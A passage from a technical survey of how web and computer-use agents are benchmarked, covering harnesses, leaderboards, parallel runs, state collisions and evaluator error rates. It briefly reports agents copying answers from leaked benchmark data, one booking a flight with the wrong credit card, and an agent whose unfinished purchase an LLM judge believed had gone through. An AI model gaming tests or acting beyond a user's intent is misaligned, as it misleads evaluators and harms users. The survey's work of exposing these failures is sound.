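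This only works if the agent did not cause the crash. If the agent's own code crashed the episode, relaunching it gives the agent another attempt that a user might not get. AgentLab's standard agent treats malformed replies more strictly. If the model can't produce a reply that the program can read in four attempts, the episode counts as a failure.

Crashes can account for a large share of recorded failures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a language model to search its logs for signs of crashes, and the model flagged 56% of the AssistantBench episodes that scored zero as probable browser or scaffold crashes. That figure is uncertain because the model inferred a crash when an episode ended without an answer and neither repeated failed actions nor the step limit explained it. The paper also found agents that hit a rate limit, did not retry and reported no error, so the harness marked their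 answers as wrong.

Newer tools record such cases separately. The AI Alliance asks submitters to its *CUBE Registry*, a public catalogue of benchmarks and results, to count successes, clean failures, episodes that reached the step limit, system errors and missing episodes. Readers can then see how much of a low score might come from broken software. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for NeMo Gym, the company's system for training and testing agents, describe health checks that search saved episodes for failed model calls and missing turns.

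### Six models on the same benchmarks in 2024

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used BrowserGym and AgentLab to test six models with the same scaffold, GenericAgent. GenericAgent gave each model the accessibility tree, the error from its last action and its earlier reasoning. It added screenshots only on VisualWebArena, where the team tested just the three models that could process images.

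The table below shows the results in percent. The figures for WebLINX and AssistantBench are averages that include partial credit, and the others are success rates.

| Benchmark | Episodes per model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 Mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 625 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 56.6 |
| WorkArena L1 | 330 | 56.4 | 45.5 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
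| WorkArena L2 | 235 | 39.1 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| WorkArena L3 | 235 | 0.4 | not rerun | not rerun | not rerun | not rerun | not rerun |
| WebArena | 812 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 28.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 21.0 | 26.7 | – | – | – | 16.9 |
| AssistantBench | 181 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| WebLINX | 2,650 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| Cost without VisualWebArena | | $895 | $721 | $971 | $850 | $79 | $76 |

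These models are long out of date, but their results show why it is worth testing on several benchmarks. o1 Mini and Claude scored about the same on WorkArena L1. On the longer L2 tasks, which use the same business platform, Claude completed 39.1% and o1 Mini 14.9%. GPT-4o scored lower than Claude on WebArena but higher on VisualWebArena. Some of the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

Running all six models cost about $3,600, not counting VisualWebArena. Price per token was a poor predictor of total cost. o1 Mini was the most expensive model to run because it produced about 14 times as many output tokens as GPT-4o, at only a slightly higher price per token. Claude's total includes $191.50 for WorkArena L3, where it completed one of 235 tasks. The team did not rerun the other models on L3 because it expected them to score zero again. Without L3, Claude would have cost about $703, slightly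 less than GPT-4o.

The cost per completed task also varied widely. Including failed attempts, Claude's cost was about $0.05 per completed task on MiniWoB and about $3.26 on WorkArena L2.

GPT-4o scored 31.4% on WebArena, almost eight points higher than an older version of the model had scored with a very similar scaffold. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that further training had improved the model's reasoning, but also that material from the public benchmarks may have entered its training data. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

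The other is AssistantBench, where the best score was 6.9%, while an agent on the benchmark's own leaderboard had scored 27%. The team explains that GenericAgent was not designed to search for information. A shared scaffold makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores can be far below what an agent built for the task would achieve.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) varies the scaffold as well as the model. BrowserGym controls what an agent receives and can do at every step, while HAL leaves those choices to the agent's developer. The developer supplies one Python function, `run`, which takes a task and returns an answer. Inside that function, the agent can use any browser, page format and tools.

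HAL's harness can create a separate virtual machine for each task, copy in the files, run the agent and stop it at the time limit. It then scores the answer with the benchmark's code and deletes the machine. It also logs every model call and its cost. For its 2025 paper, the team ran 21,730 episodes with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, using hundreds of virtual machines. The runs took hours instead of weeks and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per episode. Online-Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA covered web tasks, and the other six covered programming, science and airline customer service.

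Higher spending often did not improve results. The most expensive model was among those offering the best accuracy for their cost on only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was among them on seven. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also compares the same models at lower and higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. According to its abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the detailed results show only that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Because most of these figures come from single runs, they are better evidence that extra reasoning brought no consistent gain than that it did harm.

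On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models scored higher with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models scored higher with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would therefore favour one company's models.

The team also built a general scaffold that worked on several benchmarks without changes, and compared it with scaffolds built for each benchmark. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. So the loss of accuracy in the 2024 AssistantBench result was probably not specific to GenericAgent.

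Web tasks were the most expensive to test. Evaluating an agent once on Online-Mind2Web cost over $450 on average, compared with $13 on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online-Mind2Web because it expected those evaluations to cost about $20,000.

### What HAL's logs revealed

HAL's team used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches trajectories for behaviour the researchers describe. The main analysis covered 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench and two other benchmarks.

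In eight AssistantBench episodes, the agent found the answer in a copy of the benchmark's data or in a research paper, so a correct answer was weak evidence of its ability to browse. Other agents took actions that would have been harmful outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. The usual success rate counts these harmful actions like any other failure, even though a customer would much prefer an agent that gave up.

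The logs also revealed a serious fault in TAU-bench, which tests agents on airline customer service. A scaffold in its official code put worked examples into the prompt, and some of them came from the test itself. HAL's team had spent about $1,000 on evaluations with this scaffold before it discovered the leak, and it discarded the results. A harness can run a flawed scaffold without any error, so only examining the content could have caught the leak.

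In AssistantBench, agents are supposed to return an empty answer if they cannot find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to write a reply and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold's instructions and explained why they had no answer, and the evaluator scored the explanation as an answer.

Automatic log reading also produces errors. When people checked samples of the flagged trajectories, they agreed with 87% of the flags for ignored instructions on AssistantBench, 94% on TAU-bench, and all 31 flags they examined for self-checking on CORE-Bench. These checks do not measure how many problems the model missed, so eight is best treated as a minimum for the number of copied answers.

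### CUBE: wrap a benchmark once

BrowserGym is limited to the web, and a benchmark connected to HAL still needs a new adapter before another platform can use it. CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) is a proposed standard that would let a benchmark's creator write one adapter for all platforms. CUBE's lead architect is Alexandre Lacoste, one of BrowserGym's leaders.

Lacoste and colleagues divide the standard into four layers:

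- The task layer covers a single episode. An agent asks which tools it has and calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. The harness uses commands modelled on Gym to reset the task and score it. MCP also lets an agent start a slow web search and do something else while it waits, whereas Gym's `step` makes it wait for each action to finish.
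- The benchmark layer covers whatever the tasks have in common, such as WebArena's websites. The harness can list the tasks, start one with a chosen seed, check on those running and shut them down.
- The package layer covers installation. The benchmark's creator states what it needs, such as a container or a virtual machine, and the platform decides whether to provide this on a laptop, in the cloud or on a university cluster.
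- The registry layer is a searchable catalogue with each benchmark's licence, size and hardware requirements. The code and data stay with their owners.

Every package must also include a few debug tasks and a scripted agent that solves them. Running the script shows whether the benchmark is installed properly, without paying for a language model. The reward must reach 1.0 every time. A stress test also checks that resets work, that simultaneous tasks stay separate, and that the benchmark keeps to its stated limits, including memory.

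These checks are valuable, but they would miss some bad evaluators. The toy rule that accepts any reply containing "1879" would pass, because a scripted agent that answers "1879" gets full marks. To catch the fault, the package would also need a scripted agent that gives a wrong answer and should score zero. A listing in the registry also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark runs well under load. According to AI Alliance, the full stress test happens after a benchmark joins the catalogue, and a benchmark that fails stays listed as "degraded".

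CUBE is not yet widely used. The paper counted nine wrapped benchmarks in March 2026. A later announcement by the AI Alliance, the group of companies and research institutions that hosts the project, gives ten, out of 307 published agent benchmarks, and says that connections to the major platforms are still in development. The AI Alliance's *Common Unified Benchmark Environments*, the software's download page, labels it an alpha version whose interfaces may change. Platforms and benchmark creators each have little reason to adopt the standard until more of the other group does. Lacoste and colleagues hope to overcome this by wrapping popular benchmarks themselves and recruiting platforms early.

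They also respond to the suggestion that researchers should agree on a small set of good benchmarks. They argue that agents would become too specialised for that set, and that the set would stop reflecting real use. This concern is reasonable, but wrapping a benchmark does not repair its broken tasks. A team with a limited budget may learn more from five well-maintained benchmarks than from fifty that are easy to install.

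### AgentBeats: the benchmark as an agent

AgentBeats turns the benchmark itself into an agent. This "judge agent" contains the environment and scoring rules, sends tasks to the agent under test, collects the results and calculates the score. The two agents communicate through A2A, a protocol from Google for passing tasks between agents, and use MCP for tools. Because it wraps a whole benchmark, a judge agent does more than an LLM judge, which only decides whether an episode succeeded.

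AgentBeats' documentation argues that ordinary benchmarks force developers to modify their agents for testing, so the tested version may differ from the one customers use. With A2A, a common protocol, developers can submit the real product, whatever its internal design. But the test websites and tasks may still be quite unlike those customers bring, so the documentation goes too far when it says that the results directly reflect performance in production.

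The approach has attracted more participants than CUBE. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month open competition with 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 agents under test. It also found that scores for coding agents agreed with published results, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the same holds for web tasks. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes a final round, with a deadline in May 2026, for general-purpose agents that had to perform consistently across many benchmarks.

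*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), in which a separate team used the method for logic problems, describes more limited benefits. It says the main advantage is less integration work, because a developer connects an agent once instead of once per benchmark. Conventional benchmarks can handle timeouts and similar problems just as well.

CUBE and AgentBeats overlap, but they could be used together. The CUBE paper, which shares an author (Lacoste) with the AgentBeats paper, suggests that a judge agent could run a CUBE benchmark through a small connector. CUBE would then install and manage the websites, and AgentBeats would communicate with the agent.

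| System | What an agent's developer supplies | What a benchmark's creator supplies | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym and AgentLab | a function that chooses the next action | setup and validation functions | 6 web benchmarks |
| HAL | a function that takes a task and returns an answer | task data and scoring code | 9 benchmarks in 4 fields |
| CUBE | an agent that can call the supplied tools | a Python package with tools, resource needs and debug tasks | 10 benchmarks |
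| AgentBeats | an agent that supports A2A | a judge agent | 298 judge agents in a competition |

### What a common interface cannot standardise

A wrapper can change the benchmark inside it. If a new adapter describes pages differently or offers different commands, the tasks may become easier or harder even though the benchmark's name stays the same. CUBE lets researchers swap the tools on purpose, which is useful for experiments but means that two "WebArena" scores obtained through CUBE may come from different tests. NVIDIA's *Add a benchmark* calls fidelity to the original the most important principle for additions to NeMo Gym. Harbor, a platform that grew out of a benchmark for command-line tasks, runs parity experiments to check that its adapters reproduce the original results.

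Benchmarks that share a common set of commands can also still require different computing setups. Harbor gives each task its own container, which suits programming tasks but not websites that many tasks share. At the time of the CUBE paper, Harbor's catalogue included neither WebArena nor OSWorld. CUBE provides a way to describe shared websites, but someone still has to keep episodes that use them from interfering with each other.

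The companies that supply the models also control settings that testers cannot make equal. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that a popular library for connecting to models set "high" reasoning effort to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI did not disclose what its own setting meant. OpenRouter, which passes requests to several providers, could by default send one request to a more heavily compressed version of a model than the next. Two episodes with identical harness settings may therefore have run on slightly different models.

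The scores also mean different things on different benchmarks. BrowserGym returns a number called the reward for every benchmark, but on WorkArena it measures whether the agent completed a whole task, and on WebLINX it measures how closely one action matched a person's, so an average across the two would be hard to interpret.

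## How many tasks can run at once, and what sets the limit?

A browser episode spends most of its time waiting for two remote servers, one running the language model and the other running the website. The tester's computer mainly drives a browser and passes text back and forth, so it can handle many episodes at once. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that AgentLab can run up to 20 episodes on a laptop, and 50 to 100 on a server with many processor cores and plenty of memory. AgentLab's documentation, ServiceNow's *Main package for developing agents and experiments*, gives 10 to 50 per computer, depending on memory.

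Each worker process takes an episode from a queue, runs it to the end and takes the next one. By default, AgentLab manages the workers with Ray, a library for distributing work that can also pool several computers. Browser software sometimes hangs, and a hung episode would block its worker until someone restarted the Study. With Ray, AgentLab automatically ends episodes that exceed a time limit, which by default is 60 seconds times the maximum number of steps, or 30 minutes for a WebArena episode.

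In practice, the model provider, the websites and the data on those websites all limit how many tasks can run at once, even when the tester has enough computers to run more. Without those limits, adding computers could shorten a benchmark to the length of its longest episode.

### Rate limits and busy servers

When dozens of episodes run at once, the model provider's rate limit is usually the bottleneck, according to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues. The traffic can be roughly estimated from their published totals. Excluding VisualWebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed 276 million input tokens over 28,830 steps, or about 9,600 per step. An average step took just under 10 seconds, so a worker running continuously sends about 59,000 tokens a minute. Twenty workers send 1.2 million a minute, and 100 workers send 5.9 million. If a provider accepted 2 million tokens a minute, about 34 workers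 would reach the limit, and any more would mostly receive errors and wait.

The websites also limit how many tasks can run at once. The BrowserGym team ran up to 20 episodes at once on MiniWoB, whose tasks are single pages, but fewer on WebArena and WorkArena to avoid overloading the servers. Its copy of WebArena ran on cloud machines with 8 processors and 32 GB of memory, which served every browser in the experiment.

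Any other service that the episodes share can become a bottleneck. OSWorld's tasks used to download their starting files from Google Drive. XLANG Lab reports that Google Drive temporarily blocked the downloads for everyone whenever there were too many, so the team moved the files elsewhere.

### Two agents, one shopping cart

Faster servers don't prevent state collisions, in which episodes change the same data. In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, two agents are using the same customer account in WebArena's shop, one to buy a phone case and the other to buy a desk lamp.

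1. The first agent adds the phone case to the cart.
2. The second agent adds the lamp. The shop stores one cart per customer, so the cart now contains both items.
3. The first agent goes to the checkout and places the order without looking at the contents. It has bought a phone case and a lamp.
4. The second agent opens the cart and finds it empty.

An evaluator that checks the exact contents of the order will fail the first agent for an item it never chose. The second agent may add the lamp again and pass after some wasted steps, or it may decide the shop is broken and give up. Both could have passed if the first agent had checked out before the second added the lamp, so the verdicts depend on a few seconds of timing unrelated to either agent's ability.

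Collisions can also produce false positives. If both tasks required adding the same phone case to the cart, an agent that did nothing could pass because the other agent had added it.

Episodes can interfere with each other even if they don't run at the same time. An order placed in one episode stays in the customer's history, which changes the answer to a later question about how much that customer has spent. According to ServiceNow's documentation, an agent working on WebArena's task 323 could change the site so that task 201 becomes impossible.

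A reset removes these leftovers, but AgentLab takes about five minutes to reset WebArena, which it does before testing each agent. Resetting before each of the 812 tasks would add almost 68 hours. Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks don't require a reset, and they expected resets to add little to the total time because the models are slow. That is reasonable if one agent does the tasks one at a time and the tester restarts only the affected site. With 20 episodes in progress, restarting the shop would interrupt every other episode using it.

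### Putting the tasks in order

For WebArena and VisualWebArena, BrowserGym supplies a dependency graph showing which tasks must finish before others can start. For example, two questions about a customer's past orders could run side by side, but a task that places a new order would have to wait until both had been answered. A free worker may take a task only after every task it depends on has finished.

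Long chains of dependent tasks limit how many episodes can run at once. Suppose all 812 tasks take equally long and the longest chain contains 203 of them. The tasks in that chain must run one after another, so the benchmark takes at least as long as 203 episodes, however many workers there are. On average, then, at most 812 / 203 = 4 episodes can run at once. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that the real dependency graphs allow two to four. With 20 workers, at least 16 would usually be idle.

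The order must also be preserved when an interrupted run resumes. When a tester reloads an unfinished Study, AgentLab keeps the completed episodes in the list as placeholders with nothing to run, so the remaining tasks keep their correct dependencies. Joblib, the other library AgentLab can use to run episodes in parallel, can't handle dependency graphs.

A dependency graph can only account for the changes that tasks are supposed to make. An agent that misreads its instructions and deletes the wrong product may still spoil a later task. ServiceNow therefore describes the dependencies only as a way to minimise corruption of the site.

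Testers can switch the dependencies off to run more episodes at once. ServiceNow warns that this "might reduce performance by 1–2%", but gives no experiment to support the figure. A loss of that size would be acceptable in a quick check of a new prompt, but a problem in a published comparison of two agents whose scores are two points apart.

AgentLab tests different agents on WebArena one after another, with a reset in between. This rules out testing models from several providers at the same time, which would be an easy way around rate limits. Separate copies of the sites would solve the problem, but the documentation says AgentLab does not support them and suggests that users write their own script.

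WorkArena is much easier to run in parallel. Its tasks create and clean up their own records, and Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues say its design prevents collisions. Kerboua and colleagues, however, say it provides only partial isolation. ServiceNow recommends WorkArena to testers who want smoother parallel runs, although its servers can still become overloaded.

### How long does WebArena take?

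In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 812 WebArena episodes took 18.6 hours in total, counting each episode's full length even when several ran at once. There were 5,493 steps, averaging 12.2 seconds each. The environment took 11.6 hours, or 7.6 seconds per step, and most of the other 7 hours was spent waiting for the model.

A faster model could therefore have saved at most 7 hours. On MiniWoB, the environment took only 0.7 of 3.1 hours, so most of the waiting was for the model.

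In the ideal case, a benchmark's running time is the total length of its episodes divided by the number of workers. The table is calculated as if all six agents in the experiment had taken as long as Claude.

| Workers | One agent | Six agents in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 hours | 111.6 hours |
| 4 | 4.7 hours | 27.9 hours |
| 20 | 0.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

Six five-minute resets add another half hour. With four workers, the most that the dependency graph allows, testing all six agents takes more than a day. If each agent had four workers and its own copy of the websites, the six tests could run at the same time and finish in under five hours, but this would require six sets of servers.

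These are minimum times, calculated as if workers were never idle. In practice, a worker may have to wait for a task that others depend on, or for the last long episode to finish. The times also exclude delays from rate limits and from relaunching crashed episodes. Other models may be slower than Claude or take more steps.

The most doubtful assumption is that the websites respond as quickly to 20 agents as to four. If heavier traffic doubled the time spent in the environment from 11.6 to 23.2 hours, the total would rise to 30.2 hours, and 20 workers would need 1.5 hours instead of 0.9. If the servers could only handle requests from four episodes at a time, the environment time alone would take 2.9 hours, and adding more workers would not shorten the run. A tester can detect either slowdown by adding workers gradually and checking whether the average environment time per step rises.

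### A separate copy for every episode

The most thorough way to prevent collisions is to give every episode its own websites. WebArena-Pro, a 2026 benchmark with 20 self-hosted applications, does this. At the start of each episode, it launches a fresh container, waits until the site is ready, logs in and opens the starting page. Episodes therefore cannot affect one another, and tasks can run in any order.

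Kerboua and colleagues keep startup short by storing the data in the container images, so most sites don't have to load it at each start. The exception is ERPNext, a business application. The compressed images range from 48.8 MB for a university course site to 30.1 GB for a video site, and all 20 total about 45 GB. Almost a third of the tasks involve two or more sites and so need several containers. The reported cost of testing an agent, between $166 and about $800, covers the model's API charges but not the computers that host the websites.

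The older WebArena sites are harder to copy in large numbers. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, with ordinary Docker containers, each copy of WebArena's shop took 9.0 seconds to start and used another 6.78 GiB of disk space. Docker lets containers share files they haven't changed, but if a site changes one record in a database file of several gigabytes, Docker has to copy the whole file.

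WEBSERV uses a different container system, Incus, which works with small blocks of data instead of whole files. All copies share the original blocks, and each stores only the blocks it has changed. This technique, called copy-on-write, reduced the disk space per copy to 28 MiB and the startup time to 1.8 seconds. Two hundred copies would need less than 6 GiB on top of the original, compared with about 1,350 GiB under Docker.

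Each copy of the shop needed about 1.7 GiB of memory with either system. Lu and colleagues report running more than 200 copies on one machine with 128 virtual processors and 1,024 GiB of memory. Each 32 GB machine in the BrowserGym experiment would have had room for fewer than 20. The measured starting times come from launching ten copies one after another, so they don't show how long it takes to start 200 together.

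GitLab, the software-development site, is a harder case. It needs at least 4 GB of memory and can take several minutes to start, according to ServiceNow's *GitLab*. An average WebArena episode lasted only about 82 seconds in the 2024 experiment, so starting a fresh GitLab could take longer than the episode itself. WEBSERV can avoid this wait by cloning a copy that is already running.

Other teams use the same approach to train agents, which requires even more episodes than testing. *AMBER* (2026) describes a system in which every WebArena episode has its own browser session and website container. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) reports problems with running WebArena at scale: requests to the websites frequently timed out, and retries while launching containers took up a considerable share of the time.

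In February 2026, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* announced smaller images for the corrected edition of WebArena. According to ServiceNow's *Environments*, the shop shrank from 117 GB to 13.3 GB, the forum from 107 GB to 8.4 GB, and GitLab from 155 GB to 31.6 GB. The encyclopedia and the map still require separate downloads of about 100 GB and 60 GB.

These images make WebArena easier to install on several machines, but they don't isolate episodes running on the same machine. *WebArena Verified*, the benchmark's entry in the CUBE registry by Gontier, Younis and colleagues, lists a maximum of four concurrent tasks. Testers can also save time by running fewer tasks, and WebArena Verified includes a subset of 258 difficult ones for this purpose.

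### OSWorld's move to the cloud

OSWorld gives each agent an entire desktop computer, so finding enough machines was a bigger concern than keeping agents from interfering with each other. The first version used VMware to run virtual computers on the tester's own machine, but this was slow and used a lot of resources. In 2024, XLANG Lab added a Docker-based version that could run 8 or even 16 desktops on one server.

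The team then followed the example of WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark that had used cloud machines to cut its running time from over 10 hours to 20 minutes. OSWorld-Verified, the 2025 edition, can run up to 50 desktops at once on Amazon's cloud and finishes in minutes instead of more than 10 hours. It has 369 tasks, so each of the 50 machines runs seven or eight.

After the move, the office program LibreOffice took a minute to open, because a new cloud machine fetches parts of its disk image only when a program first needs them. An agent that started working during that minute would have seen an unfinished screen. The team cut the image from 50 GB to 25 GB, changed the disk settings and adjusted the pauses between actions for different types of machine.

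### Can heavy load change the scores?

Before the move, XLANG Lab noticed that OSWorld scores correlated with the performance of the tester's machine, though it gives no figures. Web agents probably have a similar problem because, as Lu and colleagues point out, many systems wait a fixed time after each action before recording the page. If a busy server takes longer than that, the model receives an old or half-loaded page and may repeat an action that had already worked. WEBSERV instead waits until the page has had no outstanding network requests for a short period, such as half a second.

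Lu and colleagues do not measure how often load causes such errors. They report large gains over the original WebArena. For example, GPT-4o completed 43.3% of the GitLab tasks with WEBSERV, compared with 10.0% in an earlier paper by another team. But WEBSERV changed the page descriptions, the available actions, the waiting rule and the isolation of episodes together, so the gains are weak evidence about the effect of load.

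Load can also lower scores by making episodes run out of time. AgentLab's default limit of 30 minutes is generous. At the average speed in 2024, a WebArena episode that used all 30 steps would take about six minutes, so it would have to run five times slower to reach the limit. Under a stricter limit, a smaller slowdown would cause failures.

The best measurements come from programming benchmarks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, 5.8% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% did, and the success rate was six percentage points higher.

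Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Tripling the limits reduced errors to 2.1% but did not measurably change the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further increased success by almost four points, mainly because agents could use methods that needed a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised success by 1.5 points. Web agents rarely install large programs, so the effect may be smaller still for them, but this is a guess.

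Anthropic varied the resources per task and mentions the number of tasks running at once only as a possible influence. It also saw success rates change with the time of day, probably because the model's API was slower at busy times, but it has not quantified this. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found signs of both problems in its Terminal-Bench logs. Tasks running at once shared the network connection, which slowed their downloads, and slow or repeated model calls used up the time allowed for each task. Removing the memory and time limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points, mostly on a few tasks that kept running out of time.

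Rate limits can have the same effect on tasks with deadlines. *ARE* (2025), which describes a simulated environment for testing agents, reports lower scores on time-sensitive tasks when providers' rate limits delayed the agents. Its developers left those results out because they could not reproduce them.

How an evaluation handles interrupted episodes matters more as interruptions become common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded the roughly 27% of Terminal-Bench trials that were infrastructure failures. When an agent ran out of time, the evaluator still checked the work done so far, and 11.8% of these attempts passed. They would have been scored as failures if the evaluator had failed every agent that reached the time limit.

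*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, has unusually clear rules for which runs to score. Across eight agents, it scored 768 runs. It excluded another 215 that ended in API failures and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled, and replaced them with continued or new runs. Timeouts and running out of memory counted as the agent's failures. The choice of runs never depended on their results, so nobody could pick the best ones. But the timeout rule is fair only if the load is similar for every agent, since a slow server can make a good agent time out.

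One solution is to set limits loose enough that they don't affect the result. Terminal-Bench 4.0 did this by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that left the scores unchanged. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

A direct test for web agents would run one agent on the same tasks with 1, 4 and 20 workers, several times each, and compare speed and success rates. None of these works reports such a test. The nearest figure is ServiceNow's unsupported estimate that ignoring WebArena's dependencies leads to a loss of 1–2%, which covers collisions but not slow servers.

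## How is success decided, and how often is the verdict wrong?

An evaluator produces a false negative when it records a failure even though the agent did what the user asked, and a false positive when it records a success even though the agent didn't. Some failures come from broken tasks, which no agent can complete as released, so these failures aren't evidence about the agent. A task may be broken because, for example, a search engine blocks all bots or a requested file doesn't exist.

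Two rates describe how reliable an evaluator is. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly successful episodes that it fails, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly failed episodes that it passes. Many audits instead report the share of recorded failures that are wrong, which can be very different. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator wrongly fails 16 of those 80 and correctly fails the other 20. The FNR is 20%, but 16 of the 36 recorded failures, or 44%, are wrong. With the same evaluator, this share grows as agents improve.

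### Six ways to decide success

Text matching compares the agent's answer with a stored one. An exact match can fail because of a few extra words. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, where the question is which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the evaluator accepts only the bare name. A looser rule that searches for the name anywhere in the reply would accept this sentence, but it would also accept a reply denying that Acadia is the closest park, or a list of every park in the region. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns about both problems, and about answers simple enough for an agent to guess.

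Address and page checks look at the final URL or the contents of a page. They suit tasks such as opening a to-do list. They can reject an agent that reached the right place by another route, and the stored address may be wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for operating computers, lists a WebArena task for which it had to replace one sorting parameter in the expected URL. These checks can also pass an agent that fails the task, such as one that opens the page with the answer but never reports it.

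Database checks query the site's records, as WorkArena's evaluator did with the laptop order. The agent's wording doesn't matter, but the check covers only what its author thought of. It may reject a valid result the author didn't foresee, or pass an agent that placed the correct order and then a second, unwanted one. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend listing every acceptable final state and also checking records that should not have changed.

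Some evaluators check network traffic, which consists of the browser's requests and the site's replies. ClawBench uses this method for purchases that it blocks before they go through. Testers can save the traffic and rescore an old episode without running the website. However, a request shows only what the browser sent, and the site may have stored something else.

Testers who control a site's code can make its pages log meaningful events, such as "economy tariff selected". WebForge uses a related method, answer codes. The page calculates these codes in the agent's own browser, so Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data and scramble the program to make cheating harder.

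Finally, an LLM judge reads the instruction and the trajectory and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can handle unexpected wording and routes, and on many live sites it is the only automatic option. Its typical error is to accept the agent's account as true. In one VisualWebArena episode, the user asked for the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, told the user about them and stopped without buying anything. The GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

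### Rules that fail too many, judges that pass too many

AgentRewardBench compares rules and LLM judges on the same episodes. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 episodes from four models on five web benchmarks, and six experts decided whether each agent had succeeded. On the test portion, 83.8% of the episodes that the benchmarks' official rules passed were real successes (precision). The rules passed 55.9% of all real successes (recall), so they wrongly failed about 44%. The best of the 12 LLM judges had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

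The published percentages for WebArena imply the following counts for 310 episodes.

| Evaluator's verdict | Success according to experts | Failure according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules: pass | 64 | 17 |
| Official rules: fail | 55 | 174 |
| GPT-4o judge: pass | 106 | 45 |
| GPT-4o judge: fail | 13 | 146 |

According to the experts, the agents completed 38% of the tasks. The rules marked 46% of these successes as failures and 9% of the failures as successes, which gave a success rate of 26%. The judge marked 11% of the successes as failures and 24% of the failures as successes, which gave a success rate of 49%.

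Zhu and colleagues report the opposite effect, that faults in WebArena's text matching inflate measured performance by 5.2%, but they do not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The two findings are compatible because a rule can accept some wrong answers and reject many more correct ones. Both errors appear in the table, where the 55 false negatives in this sample outnumber the 17 false positives.

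The expert labels contain errors too. A second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of GPT-4o's WebArena episodes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench episodes that the experts had labelled successful and rejected 8 of them under its own guidelines. If the experts were too generous, the rules' true false negative rate is lower than 46%.

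Some wrong verdicts come from flaws in the tasks themselves. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks and found annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, in 75 of them and evaluation problems in another 59. For instance, some tasks required an exact match without telling the agent to return only the answer. The share of flawed tasks in this subset should not be assumed to hold for all 812 tasks in the benchmark. Stored answers can also be wrong. *Surfer 2* corrected one from 24 orders to 21. With the old answer, the benchmark would have failed an agent that counted correctly and passed one that made the same mistake as the annotator.

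### Two audits of recorded failures

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each reviewed every trajectory, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them without seeing the models' labels: all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The final verdicts came from the human reviews for those 104 episodes and from the models' shared verdict for the other 46.

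| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

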